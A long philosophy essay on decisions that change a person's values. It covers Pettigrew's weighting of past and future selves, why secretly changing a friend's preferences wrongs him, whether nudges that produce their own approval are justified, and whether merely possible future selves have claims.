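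Under the rule, the businessman Fogel might become has a say only about the life in which he exists, so only Fogel's radical selves judge the life in which he stays a radical. If they value that life at 10, while the radical values the meat-packing job at 4 and the businessman values it at 12, Fogel is in the same position as the prospective parent. He should refuse the job unless his present self's weight is below a quarter. The theory therefore allows him to avoid becoming the businessman, but only after he takes into account how contented the businessman would have been.

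### Setting the weights

Burri points out that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he writes that morality, or something like it, also requires people to give some weight to their future selves, because their decisions affect those selves. He concedes that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

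Giving each self equal weight may not be neutral, because the result depends on how many selves are counted. If the prospective parent counts one self before adoption and one after, the present self gets half the weight, and he stays childless. If he counts a self for each year and expects to live another forty, the present self gets one forty-first, and the future selves who favor parenthood easily outweigh it. Moreno treats a self as lasting as long as a set of values does, which would support counting two. But then a parent who keeps the same values for forty years gets no more weight than the man who is about to change his mind.

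Pettigrew, drawing on Parfit, suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values. According to Burri, this weighting helps prevent people from feeling alienated from their decisions and from abandoning their values as soon as another set would be better satisfied.

That may be a sensible guide to how much a person should care about her later selves, but it fits badly with the idea that they have claims. A stranger shares no memories with her, yet he still has a full claim that she not poison him. If Parfit's smoking boy gives little enough weight to himself at sixty-five, the average will favor smoking. A theory on which selves share decisions probably needs a minimum that no later self can fall below, perhaps based on Viganò's list of what every later self needs.

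Burri's main objection is that the theory gives less practical help than Pettigrew wants. Her example is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him an irreversible option to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He likes the idea now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up, and giving more weight to his closest self supports this. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should lock in the portraits, but Burri thinks it at least reasonable for her to side with her later self, whose values are arguably better.

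Pettigrew could give extra weight to morally better preferences, as Burri says, because he never claimed to have listed everything that matters. But the answer would then depend mostly on judgments about charity and portraits. In the 2018 manuscript, the older Fernando wants to leave the money to his children, which makes it much less obvious whose values are better. Ord's pledge raised a similar difficulty.

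Pettigrew also thinks that past selves may have a say in the decision. Suppose Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but now wants only to study physics, and she is offered both on the same day. Many philosophers would tell her to ignore the old ambition. Parfit thought it would be strange to spend his late twenties becoming a poet because a younger self had wanted to. Pettigrew makes an exception where earlier selves made substantial sacrifices that benefit the present one. Suppose a man spent decades building up an estate for his family, and after developing dementia he wants to leave it to a charity that a care-giver mentioned. His earlier selves may have some say, because they built up the estate. A lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed seems to owe his earlier selves less, since it is harder to see what they gave up for him.

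Pettigrew argues that a sacrifice can create an obligation even if nobody asked for it, which many people would deny. His example is that people have to pay their taxes partly because others pay theirs, whether or not they asked those others to. He finds it difficult to say when a sacrifice has this effect. One problem he takes up is moral blackmail, in which a self that wanted power over its successors could make sacrifices to get it and then expect to have its way. The principle gives Parfit's young Russian little claim on his older self, because the estates were an inheritance and any sacrifices that built them up were the peasants'.

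### One scale for several selves

These calculations assume that the parent's 12 is more than the childless man's 10, but it isn't obvious what makes it more. A person's choices show how he ranks his options and, when he takes risks, how large one gap between them is compared with another. They don't show where his scale begins or how big its units are. If we add 3 to every score the parent gives, he will make all the same choices, but parenthood is now worth 15 to him. It then wins whenever the present self's weight is below five elevenths, which is nearly double the previous threshold.

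Combining only the selves' rankings would avoid the problem, but two selves with opposite rankings would tie. Pettigrew therefore looks for a common scale. One candidate, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. If the only options are parenthood and staying childless, staying childless scores 1 because every self in that life prefers it. Parenthood gets 0 from the present self and 1 from the parent, so it scores 1 − *w*, where *w* is the present self's weight, and can never beat staying childless. The rule also treats a self who cares desperately the same as one who hardly cares.

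A more promising method is to find outcomes whose value stays fixed. Becoming a parent may change how much a man values parties and bedtime stories but not how he feels about toothache or a good dinner. Toothache and dinner can then serve as fixed points on a scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. This probably works for most new parents, whose tastes don't all change at once. It works worst after a thorough conversion, when it is hard to say that anything has kept its old value.

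### Weights that change with the decision-maker

Even someone who knows how much weight she gives each future self may find that those weights change as she gets older. The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised this as an objection to Parfit's defense of caring less about distant selves. Suppose a woman gives her self next year 60 percent of the weight she gives her present self, her self in ten years 30 percent, and her self in eleven years 28 percent. She can have 10 units of something good in ten years or 15 in eleven. Today she prefers the 15, because 0.28 × 15 = 4.2 is more than 0.3 × 10 = 3. Ten years later she takes the 10 units, because they are available at once and waiting a year for 15 is worth only 0.6 × 15 = 9 to her. Her tastes have not changed, but a dealer could charge her each time she changes her plan.

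Pettigrew denies that this exploitability makes her irrational, and his picture of the person suggests why. A department may pay a builder to put up a wall under one head and take it down under the next. The department has wasted its money, but each head may have given everyone's wishes a reasonable weight. Such waste would be ruled out only if every self used the same weights. Giving all selves equal weight would achieve this when the same selves will exist whatever happens, but the present self would then lose the extra weight that Pettigrew allows it.

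Hanson defended changing preferences in much the same way, by comparing one person over time to several people. Pettigrew's version has the advantage of showing what we would have to give up to be consistent. The waste is still a loss, though, and a department that kept paying builders would benefit from agreeing on a rule about walls. The woman can similarly arrange now for the 15 units, so long as she has good reason to think her present weights are better than those she will have in ten years.

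### Selves that are easy to please

An average can rise because a life gets better or because the person living it becomes easier to satisfy. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri has to choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than independence, and conservation suits her well because it allows some independence. Police work allows very little and would frustrate her now. But it would probably make her value conformity more, and then it would suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose conservation is worth 10 to every self, while police work is worth 5 to her present self and 11 to the police officer she would become. Police work has the higher average if her present self gets less than one sixth of the weight.

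Now suppose a pill would make Aneri delight in any job. She values that life at 0 today, but after taking the pill she would value it at 100. Under the average, she should take it unless her present self has at least nine tenths of the weight. Giving more weight to similar selves helps, because the woman who had taken the pill would be so unlike Aneri that a weight of one twentieth might be reasonable. The pill would then be worth only 5. But a stronger pill, which raised the later score to 1,000, would be worth 50. However small the later self's weight, a large enough score will outweigh the present one. The zero-one rule would cap the score and prevent this, but only by ignoring how strongly anyone cares.

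Small steps can also get around the safeguard. Suppose Aneri can become slightly easier to please, and the next self is so similar to her that it gets 55 percent of the weight. Staying as she is scores 10. The step is worth 9 to her and 11 to the next self, which averages 10.1 with those weights, so she takes it. The next self faces the same choice with every score one point higher. After ten steps she values her life at 20, but the original Aneri would have valued that life at 0. If the original Aneri had considered all ten steps together at the start and given the last self a weight of one tenth, the change would have scored only 2, and she would have stayed as she was.

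A solution to this problem should not discount people who are easily pleased. In his essay on dementia, Pettigrew imagines a former lawyer who once enjoyed fine food, books and art galleries, and who now likes coloring and dancing to a stereo. Observers may say that she has merely adapted to the options she has left. Pettigrew answers that people with few options often pay closer attention to what is good in them, so her new preferences may be legitimate. That is a good reason to respect what she wants now, but it gives no one a reason to bring on dementia in herself, even if she could be sure of enjoying her life afterward.

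The weighted average counts a contented later self the same whether that self is coming anyway or will exist only because the present self chose to produce it. A head of department whose colleagues enjoy committee meetings should count their enjoyment as a reason to hold some. But if she fills every vacancy with people who enjoy them, average satisfaction will rise, and her old colleagues will complain, with some justification, that she has packed the department.

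## Why changing a friend's preferences is wrong, and whether the reason applies to oneself

The old members of a packed department can complain that the head made a decision that was partly theirs to make. A man whose friend secretly changes what he wants can also complain, but it is less clear what his complaint is. He may have lost something he wanted. He may object that his friend decided what he would want, whether or not he likes the result. Or he may object to the method, because it bypassed his reasoning, as manipulation does and argument does not. All three complaints usually apply at once, so we need unusual cases to tell which of them matters. The answer affects how people may change their own preferences.

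### Four ways to keep a friend in his job

Akhlaghi's *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* describes two best friends, Siavash and Shireen. Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and Shireen is considering trying to stop him. Suppose that he has decided to teach, and that she knows a hypnotist who can rid people of an ambition and make them love the job they have. Shireen then has at least four ways to get him to want to stay.

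She could tell him about the hypnotist, and he might agree to go, because he can't afford the pay cut and the ambition is making him miserable. She could send the hypnotist to him in secret, and he would end up happier in his job than he would have been teaching. She could persuade him that he would dislike teaching by truthfully reminding him that he hates noise and early mornings. Or she could send the hypnotist in secret when he was already so miserable that he would have agreed if she had asked.

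Most people would probably say she wrongs him if she secretly makes him happier, but not if she argues with him or gets his free agreement. In the last case she should have asked, though what she did seems less bad. The table shows which complaint he could make in each case.

| How he comes to want to stay | She thwarts what he wants now | She decides for him | She bypasses his reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
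| He agrees to hypnosis | Partly | No | Not if his reasons for agreeing count |
| Secret hypnosis makes him happier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good arguments persuade him | Yes | No | No |
| Secret hypnosis makes a change he would have endorsed | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The complaint that she thwarts what Siavash wants fits our judgments worst. If only his wants mattered, hypnotizing him with his agreement would be no better than hypnotizing him without asking when he would have agreed, because his wants are the same in both cases. A good argument also leaves his wish to teach as unfulfilled as hypnosis does. One could reply that the argument only taught him facts about schools, and that he had wanted a quiet life all along. That is often true, but friends also get each other to care about new things, and nobody thinks this is wrong.

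A better reply is that he also wants not to be hypnotized in secret. But he would have a complaint even if he had never thought of the possibility. He would probably mind because it is up to him what he does with his life, which is a different complaint from saying that she went against his wants. His wants still affect how badly she wrongs him, since erasing a man's ambition is worse than erasing his taste for olives.

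### Manipulation and consent

The complaint about bypassing someone's reasoning is stronger, because it separates hypnosis from argument, but bypassing is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a literal reading covers subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but misses most everyday manipulation. People usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and think about them before giving in. A looser reading, which counts any influence other than a reason, covers too much. It would condemn graphic smoking warnings and even dressing up for a job interview, which tells the employer almost nothing about what the candidate is like on other days.

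The philosopher Massimo Renzo suggests that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning, rather than bypass it, by getting him to respond badly to the reasons he has. This covers guilt trips as well as tricks. But Shireen could change what Siavash wants without making him reason badly. Suppose she persuades the only college nearby to close its teaching course. When he hears that it has closed, he sees no point in pining for a job he can't train for, and starts learning to like the one he has. He has reasoned sensibly from the facts, but she has still done something to him that a friend shouldn't do.

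The complaint that she decided for him applies to this case as well as the other four. She decides for him when what he ends up wanting depends on her judgment rather than his. He can listen to her arguments and still leave for the school, and he can refuse hypnosis if she offers it. But when she sends the hypnotist in secret, his judgment plays no part, even if he would have agreed with her. Similarly, a surgeon who could have asked for a patient's consent but didn't is not excused by the fact that he would have given it.

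Siavash's agreement counts only if he gives it freely. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, without believing that he needs it. Similarly, if Siavash agrees to hypnosis because Shireen has threatened to end their friendship, the decision is still partly hers. Agreement can be more or less free, and there may be no exact point at which his stops counting.

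Sarah Buss doubts that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that some manipulation is harmless and even valuable, especially in courtship, which is a fair warning against treating every influence as an intrusion. She also argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, but this is a weaker objection in Siavash's case. After the hypnosis he chooses freely between his job and the school, but Shireen has already settled which of them he will want, and he had a right to settle that himself.

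If so, manipulation may not be a special kind of wrong. Sophie Gibert holds that when manipulation is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". Akhlaghi proposes a right that would fit Siavash's case, the right to decide for oneself to find out who one will become by making a life-changing choice. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so a friend doesn't have to guess what that person would want after making it. It is stronger when the choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so it protects going to university more than eating a first cheeseburger. Other considerations can outweigh it, as when somebody wants to discover who he would become by going on a killing spree.

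Akhlaghi thinks that even good arguments can infringe this right. If Siavash wants to think the matter through alone and Shireen gives him a new reason every evening, she respects his ability to reason but not his claim to do this reasoning himself. That seems right about persistent friends but excessive for someone who speaks up once. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply that introducing a new right only obscures a point they accept as true and important. An ordinary claim to run one's own life is probably enough to support the complaint against Shireen.

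### Satisfying people by changing what they want

A preference utilitarian could deny that Siavash has any complaint. On this view, an act is good if it maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, and a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can achieve this either by changing the world to fit people's preferences or by changing their preferences to fit the world. Liberal preference utilitarianism, which Zinke defends up to a point, treats both as equally good.

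Suppose that if Shireen leaves Siavash alone, he will teach and satisfy a wish of strength 5, whereas hypnosis would give him a wish of strength 9 for the job he already has. Hypnosis would then produce 9 units of satisfaction instead of 5. If nobody else is affected and only satisfaction matters, Shireen ought to have him hypnotized.

There is a better case for changing someone else's preferences than one might expect. In one of Zinke's examples, your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. You can't make the world fit her wish, so it seems right to interest her in painting, sports, or perhaps punk music. In another, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains. Someone who could get one of them to want what the other wants would be doing them both a favor. Anyone who says we should satisfy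 only the preferences people already have must explain why those should come first. If satisfaction is what is good, it is hard to see why the age of a preference should matter.

The examples are persuasive partly because their methods are mild. The daughter can try painting and give it up. If her parents hypnotized her overnight, she would be just as satisfied, but fewer readers would approve.

One objection is that people have second-order preferences that others leave their wishes alone. Zinke replies that one should change the second-order preference first and then the wish it protected, so that neither is violated. The logic is neat, but a cult might do the same, first weakening a recruit's wish to think for herself and then supplying the beliefs. Zinke notes that this method fails against someone who wants nobody to interfere with any of her preferences, including that one. But a utilitarian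 could still violate that preference and make up for it by satisfying all the others.

Zinke takes a further objection more seriously. It involves an imagined machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates intense preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone plugged in will passionately want it to be even. Satisfaction could hardly be higher, so liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we ought to plug everybody in. Zinke doesn't object to utilitarians who accept this, but most people won't, and they need a rule that limits when one may satisfy people by changing their preferences.

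Zinke finds no support within preference utilitarianism for the natural rule, which is to satisfy actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. This rule would let the parents distract their daughter and would keep everyone out of the machine. Its support seems to come from the idea that people should determine for themselves what they want, which a theory that values only satisfaction can't accommodate.

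A utilitarian can still say that secretly molding a friend's preferences usually goes badly, because people find out, stop trusting their friends, and often turn out to have been right about what suited them. Those are good reasons for Shireen to hold back in practice, but they don't explain Siavash's objection if she had guessed right about what suited him and he found out.

### The same tactics used on oneself

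The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Irving probably does the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Suppose Tonya uses the same tactics on herself. She pictures how her friends would scorn her for going back, and dwells on the worst evenings whenever she starts to remember the good ones. Hardly anyone would say that she had wronged herself even slightly.

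The tactics and their effect on what Tonya wants are much the same in both cases, and the main difference is who uses them. It may also matter that Tonya knows what she is doing, whereas Irving may have to hide what he is doing from her. But if he told her everything and carried on against her wishes, we would think worse of him, so his secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

If molding someone is wrong because it thwarts what they now want, people can wrong themselves only by making changes they don't now want. The smoker who trains herself out of wanting cigarettes doesn't wrong herself, and neither did Fogel when he turned down his father's job to stay a radical. He would have wronged himself only by taking the job and letting his convictions go. The commenter who turned the 2009 friend analogy into a moral argument had this in mind, since a future self who doesn't exist yet has no wants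 to thwart. This convenient conclusion rests on the explanation that fits the friend's case worst.

If changing a friend's preferences is wrong because it means deciding for somebody else, that objection normally doesn't apply to shaping one's own. It could apply if the later self counts as another person, but the comparison would still be imperfect because a later self can't be consulted beforehand. Shireen could have asked Siavash. In Sebo's story, the poet who shares a body with the punk rocker Doug can leave him a note, so conditioning him out of existence would mean deciding for someone she could have consulted. Fogel had no way to consult the businessman. Surgeons treat unconscious patients without asking, but they have to act for the patient's good and not their own. By that standard, Fogel would have had to consider the businessman's interests, if a man who might never exist has any.

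People can't help influencing their later preferences, but that alone doesn't make it permissible to do so deliberately. Defenders of nudges argue similarly from unavoidability when they say that a surgeon must give either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing the order deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into people. When he sees a rival for a job he wants, he deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that he had to bump into some people doesn't excuse this. If a person may deliberately shape her own preferences, it must be because she has authority over them.

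The complaint about bypassing someone's reasoning is more useful when people apply it to themselves, because it concerns the method and not the aim. It applies to self-deception but not to reflection. A smoker who chooses hypnosis after thinking about it has not bypassed her reasoning, and neither has Siavash when he agrees to it. Conditioning is harder to excuse when she drifts into it or hides its purpose from herself. The woman who gave up on medical school would have deceived herself if she had come to believe that medicine was dull. She couldn't have agreed to that as she could to hypnosis, because the belief would comfort her only while she didn't know where it came from. Fogel could have protected his convictions in a similar way by never reading anything a businessman had written.

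These are real faults, but they needn't involve a victim. Someone who avoids the other side's books may be dishonest and a worse judge of politics without wronging his future self.

### Approval that the change produces

People who change someone else's preferences often defend themselves by saying that the person is now glad of the change. Governments can make the same defense when they nudge their citizens. A nudge steers people toward one option without taking away the others, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

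In many cases the test is easy to apply. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Ted, who wishes he could stop smoking and quits when cigarette packets begin to show pictures of diseased smokers. He favors quitting both before and after he does it. The test is harder to apply to Mary. Her default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, which she likes and has no interest in switching. If her default were an expensive plan with generous cover, she would like that one just as much, so she will judge herself better off whichever way somebody nudges her.

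Sunstein concedes that the test can't be used to choose between Mary's two plans, and that one has to ask directly which is better for her. He adds that it still rules out some nudges. If an office cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer eats them and hates them, the nudge fails the test. He also admits that it isn't entirely comforting when a nudge passes the test by changing what people want, and recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

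The economist Robert Sugden, quoted at length in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, thinks it is a mistake to see such nudges as changing people's preferences at all. He also finds no psychological basis for the idea that each person has hidden preferences that would emerge if her errors were removed. Hausman (2022) makes a related criticism in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, but behavioral economists have found that people have no stable ranking to purify. If that is true of Mary, she had no earlier view of health plans for the nudge to respect or override.

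Parenthood is different, because many people have a firm view about it beforehand. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, since people may be happy with their choice either way. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a government that nudges a man into adopting a child when he would rather stay childless. He becomes a devoted father and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it gave him the preferences he judges it by.

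Pettigrew shows that approval both before and after the nudge is not enough either. Another man slightly prefers parenthood to a childless life, and values both highly. If he adopts, he will come to value his life very little, but he will value the childless alternative even less. He would approve of the nudge at both times, yet it would be better for him to stay childless with a slight regret. Pettigrew therefore asks whether each man would favor the nudge if he used a weighted average of the values all his selves hold, before and after it. In Pettigrew's example, the present self gets three quarters of the weight.

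| | Parenthood as he values it now | Parenthood as he will value it | Weighted average | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who becomes a happy father | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| The man who becomes an unhappy father | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The averages rule out the nudge for the unhappy father, as they should. They allow it for the happy father, both before the adoption and after it, when the father's own values get most of the weight. But the average of 38 depends almost entirely on the 128, which the nudge would bring about. The man's present preference for a childless life would decide the matter only if his present self had more than 29/30 of the weight. Pettigrew's test weighs the later approval against the earlier view without taking into account that the change produced the approval.

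Pettigrew also considers people who have not yet decided how much weight to give their later selves. If such a man would have given his later selves little weight and stayed childless, Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him into adopting, because a government, or anyone else with great power over his life, would be shaping what he lives for. He compares this to putting party propaganda in schools. He rejects the explanation that the man would not be the sole author of his ends, since nobody is, and the man would endorse his ends afterwards anyway.

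Siavash's complaint against Shireen is similar, and it holds whether or not he is glad afterwards. But the objection can't be to power alone, because nobody has more power over a person's later life than that person does. Government propaganda is objectionable because the government has no right to decide citizens' convictions.

Pettigrew accepts the nudge if the man would have favored adoption had he thought about it and the government has strong evidence of this. Shireen seems to have less excuse for acting on what Siavash would have said. She was dealing with one friend and could have asked him, whereas a government has to set some default for millions of people who haven't made up their minds.

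### What gratitude can show

A person's gratitude is evidence that a change was good for him only if he might not have been grateful, and the more likely he was to be grateful regardless, the weaker the evidence. Mary will be content with either plan, so her contentment is no evidence of which is better. The hypnotist makes everyone love their jobs, so Siavash would have been just as pleased if his job had been dreadful. But many people who take up the piano come to hate it, so when one of them is glad, that is some evidence that taking it up was good for that person.

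This helps with a difficulty in Schofield's claim that only a later self can release someone from a duty to that self. To tell which of the later self's approvals count, we can ask whether the process that shaped those approvals left her free to disapprove of it. A musical education usually leaves her that freedom, as do most friendships, but the hypnotist does not.

Even when gratitude is good evidence, it comes too late to be permission. Suppose the hypnosis had been unreliable, and Siavash learns years later what Shireen did and sincerely thanks her. He now has some reason to think she judged his interests well. He may also want to forgive her, and there would be nothing to forgive if his thanks meant that she had never wronged him. Someone who changes her own preferences doesn't need this kind of forgiveness unless the decision was partly somebody else's. If a woman is glad at fifty that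 she took up the piano at thirty, it was probably a good idea, but she would have been entitled to take it up even if she had come to hate it.

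## Whether selves who do not yet exist have claims

A woman takes up the piano at thirty and loves it at fifty. If she had taken up gardening instead, her later self would have been a contented gardener with no love of the piano. Neither later self existed when she chose. Anyone who thinks she owed something to her later self has to say which one, and whether a self can have a claim before it is settled that she will exist.

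### Certain selves and possible ones

Some of what the woman will want at fifty doesn't depend on her hobby. For example, she will not want her teeth to ache. Few people would say that she may neglect her teeth now because her fifty-year-old self doesn't exist yet to have that wish. A comment on the forum post *Should we discount future people* raises a similar difficulty for the idea that people count for nothing until they exist. If we were sure that a billion people would be born in a barren desert next year, it is hard to believe that we would have no reason to send water before they arrived.

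So the 2009 commenter was too quick to say that future selves have no preferences to violate because they don't exist yet. Taken literally, this would excuse Parfit's smoking boy, whose sixty-five-year-old self doesn't exist yet either. A more careful version would apply only to preferences whose existence depends on the choice. The wish for painless teeth will exist whatever is chosen, but the love of the piano will exist only if the woman takes lessons. When she chooses, the self who loves the piano is only a possible one. She can't base her decision on whether that self will exist, because the decision determines it.

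If every self a person could conceivably have been had a say, their attitudes would cancel out. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that for any attitude in favor of a life, one can imagine an equally strong one against it.

The commenter also thought that Hanson would respect the preferences of nonexistent people. Hanson's own comments in the exchange were more cautious. He agreed with Wei Dai that a person should consider how she came by her preferences, but he didn't see why she should therefore share the preferences of the other people she might have been, such as one who had inherited different genes. This doesn't settle whether those other people have claims on her, since one can owe a neighbor something without adopting his tastes. But the view the commenter attributed to Hanson goes well beyond what he needed for his argument with Wei Dai.

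### The non-identity problem, applied to preferences

Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who exist only because of the choice that seems to wrong them. In his example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and because she is so young, she gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and she could have given that child a better start. Suppose the boy's life is hard but worth living. He can't complain that she made him worse off, since otherwise he would never have existed. Parfit thought she had still made the worse choice, even though it was worse for nobody.

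Something similar seems to happen with preferences. Suppose that Fogel had joined his father's firm and come to love business. At fifty he could hardly complain that the job had ended his radicalism, because he would no longer want to be a radical, and the older Fogel who still wanted to be one would never have existed. If Fogel had instead conditioned himself to stay a radical for life, the old radical could not complain on behalf of the businessman. Each later self judges his life by preferences he has only because of the choice he would be complaining about.

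The comparison is imperfect because the girl's choice determines whether a particular boy is ever born, while Fogel exists either way and his choice only affects what he will be like. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an example that falls between these two. A couple can have their deaf baby, Stevie, fitted with a cochlear implant that would let him hear and speak. If they don't, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships and a character shaped by his deafness, and he will not wish he had become someone so different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because deafness would limit his life in important ways, though she acknowledges that this is controversial. If she is right, Stevie could be worse off without the implant and still be glad that his parents decided against it.

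Whether the non-identity problem carries over therefore depends on what makes a life go well. If only preferences matter, it carries over almost completely, because a satisfied later self could not count as worse off. If some things are good for people whatever they want, a later self can complain of having lost them. Under Viganò's list of what every later self needs, the old Fogel could complain about his health or education, but not his politics.

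### One preference now and two possible ones later

To test whether merely possible selves have claims, suppose that a woman, Ines, now prefers life in her village to life in the city. If she does nothing, she will come to prefer the city by forty. She could instead undergo conditioning that would preserve her present preference, so that at forty she would still prefer the village. Either way, she will be free to live as she then likes.

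Ines could become a forty-year-old who prefers the city or, if she conditions herself, one who prefers the village. Neither woman exists yet, though Ines today shares the second one's preference. On the view that the commenter attributed to Hanson, their not existing is no reason to ignore them. If that is right, both women have a claim, and Ines can satisfy only one of them. If nonexistent people have no claims, neither woman does. Respect for nonexistent people therefore can't explain why Ines should leave her preferences alone, unless something gives the woman who would prefer the city a better claim than the other.

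The fact that a future self will exist by default is a poor reason to give that self the stronger claim. Ines will become the city-lover if nobody interferes, which may make the city-lover seem more real than a woman whose preferences would come from conditioning. But a default can be an accident. Suppose Ines is about to swallow a pill that she thinks is a sweet, and it will make her love the city and despise her family. If the default self had the better claim, we would wrong that self by warning Ines. Stevie's parents could likewise regard leaving him deaf as the default, because the alternative is surgery, but that would not help them judge which childhood would be better for him. Many choices also have no default, as when Fogel had two job offers and had to answer both.

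Ines could instead favor whichever later self would have the stronger preference. If the city-lover would prefer the city by 9 units and the village-lover would prefer the village by 5, she would favor the city-lover. Harman's example of Mary counts against this. Mary has four children and only just manages her family, work and money. She knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She also knows that if she had the child, she would love it and be far more intensely glad of her decision than if she had prudently stopped at four. As Harman says, prudence doesn't stir the same passion as love. So the intensity of a later preference may only reflect what kind of preference it is.

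A third possibility is expected satisfaction. Suppose both preferences would have a strength of 10, but there is an even chance that a new dam will flood the village, while the city-lover has a 90 percent chance of getting the life she wants. The expected scores are 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the village and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the city. It seems a mistake for Ines to train herself to want something she probably can't have. But if she should choose whichever preference has the best prospects, she should want the sun to rise every morning instead. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) argues that desires of this kind are a problem for theories that equate a good life with satisfied desires. Poor prospects seem to be a reason not to create a preference, but it is much less clear that good prospects are a reason to create one.

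This suggests a more modest claim, which a later self has only if she comes to exist. Neither of the possible forty-year-olds has a claim to be the one who comes to exist. But if Ines signs a contract that ties her to the village for life and then lets herself become a city-lover, the woman who exists at forty will be stuck there and can complain, as a more selfish later Ord could about his pledge. Such a claim restricts what Ines may do to whichever self she becomes, but it gives her no reason to become one rather than the other. If she wants to stay as she is, only her present preference bears on that choice, and it favors the conditioning.

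### Preferring the life one did not choose

In Ines's case, each possible self likes the life she gets. Bykvist considers a person who will be dissatisfied either way. She knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own doesn't meet them and prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married. Bykvist's figures are below, with marriage as the first of the two lives. Positive numbers mean she favors a life, and negative numbers mean she dislikes it.

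| | How she rates being married | How she rates being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she led, she would prefer the other. Bykvist proposes that she compare only how much she would favor each life while living it. She would rate marriage at −2 as a wife and single life at 6 as a single woman, so single life is better for her. The 8 she would give marriage as a single woman doesn't count, because she wouldn't be married. On this view, each possible self's preferences count, but only those about the life she leads.

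This requires giving up a principle that sounds almost undeniable: if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the first life is better for her. Suppose she would rate the first life at 0 and the second at −2 if she led the first, but would rate them at 8 and 6 if she led the second. She would prefer the first life either way. But she would feel little about it while living it, whereas she would like the second while living it, even though she would think the first was better. Bykvist concludes that the second is better for her. In his simpler case, someone would rate both lives at −20 if she led the first and at 20 if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them either way, yet she would hate living the first and love living the second.

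The rejected principle can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose a person could become a fiddler, a philosopher or a priest. As a fiddler, she would rank the careers, from best to worst, as priest, fiddler, philosopher. As a philosopher, she would rank them fiddler, philosopher, priest, and as a priest, philosopher, priest, fiddler. The fiddler and the philosopher both prefer fiddling to philosophy, the philosopher and the priest both prefer philosophy to the priesthood, and the priest and the fiddler both prefer the priesthood to fiddling. If the preference two possible selves share settled which of their lives was better, each career would be better than one of the others and worse than the other.

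Bykvist thinks better information sometimes removes such conflicts. A bachelor who learns that he wouldn't enjoy being married may see no point in it and stop wanting it. But personal ideals don't depend on whether one will still hold them. Someone who wants to be honest next year wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then. Fogel's radicalism was an ideal of this sort, so he could fully believe he would be a happy businessman and still not want to become one.

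Another suggestion is that a person should go by the preferences of whichever self will actually exist. To show the problem with this, Bykvist uses the example of a philosopher who can either take a post at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. If only his actual preferences count, the life he chooses will be the better one for him. He would have to know which life he was going to choose before he could work out which he should choose, so the suggestion can't help him decide.

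Bykvist's theory gives clear answers, but it doesn't quite cover Ines, because he assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life. He says that he hasn't dealt with conflicts between earlier and later preferences or with the creation of new ones. If we extend the theory to Ines, she should compare how much she would favor the village as a villager with how much she would favor the city as a city-dweller. Her present wish to remain in the village would then matter only as one part of each life. This comparison would show which life is better for her, but not whether she would wrong anyone by choosing the other, since no second woman would exist who had missed the better life.

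### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel about them later. Harman once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning. But the fourteen-year-old can reason in the same way that she should have a child now, because she will love it and be glad she had it. Stevie's parents can argue that they will love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish he had been different.

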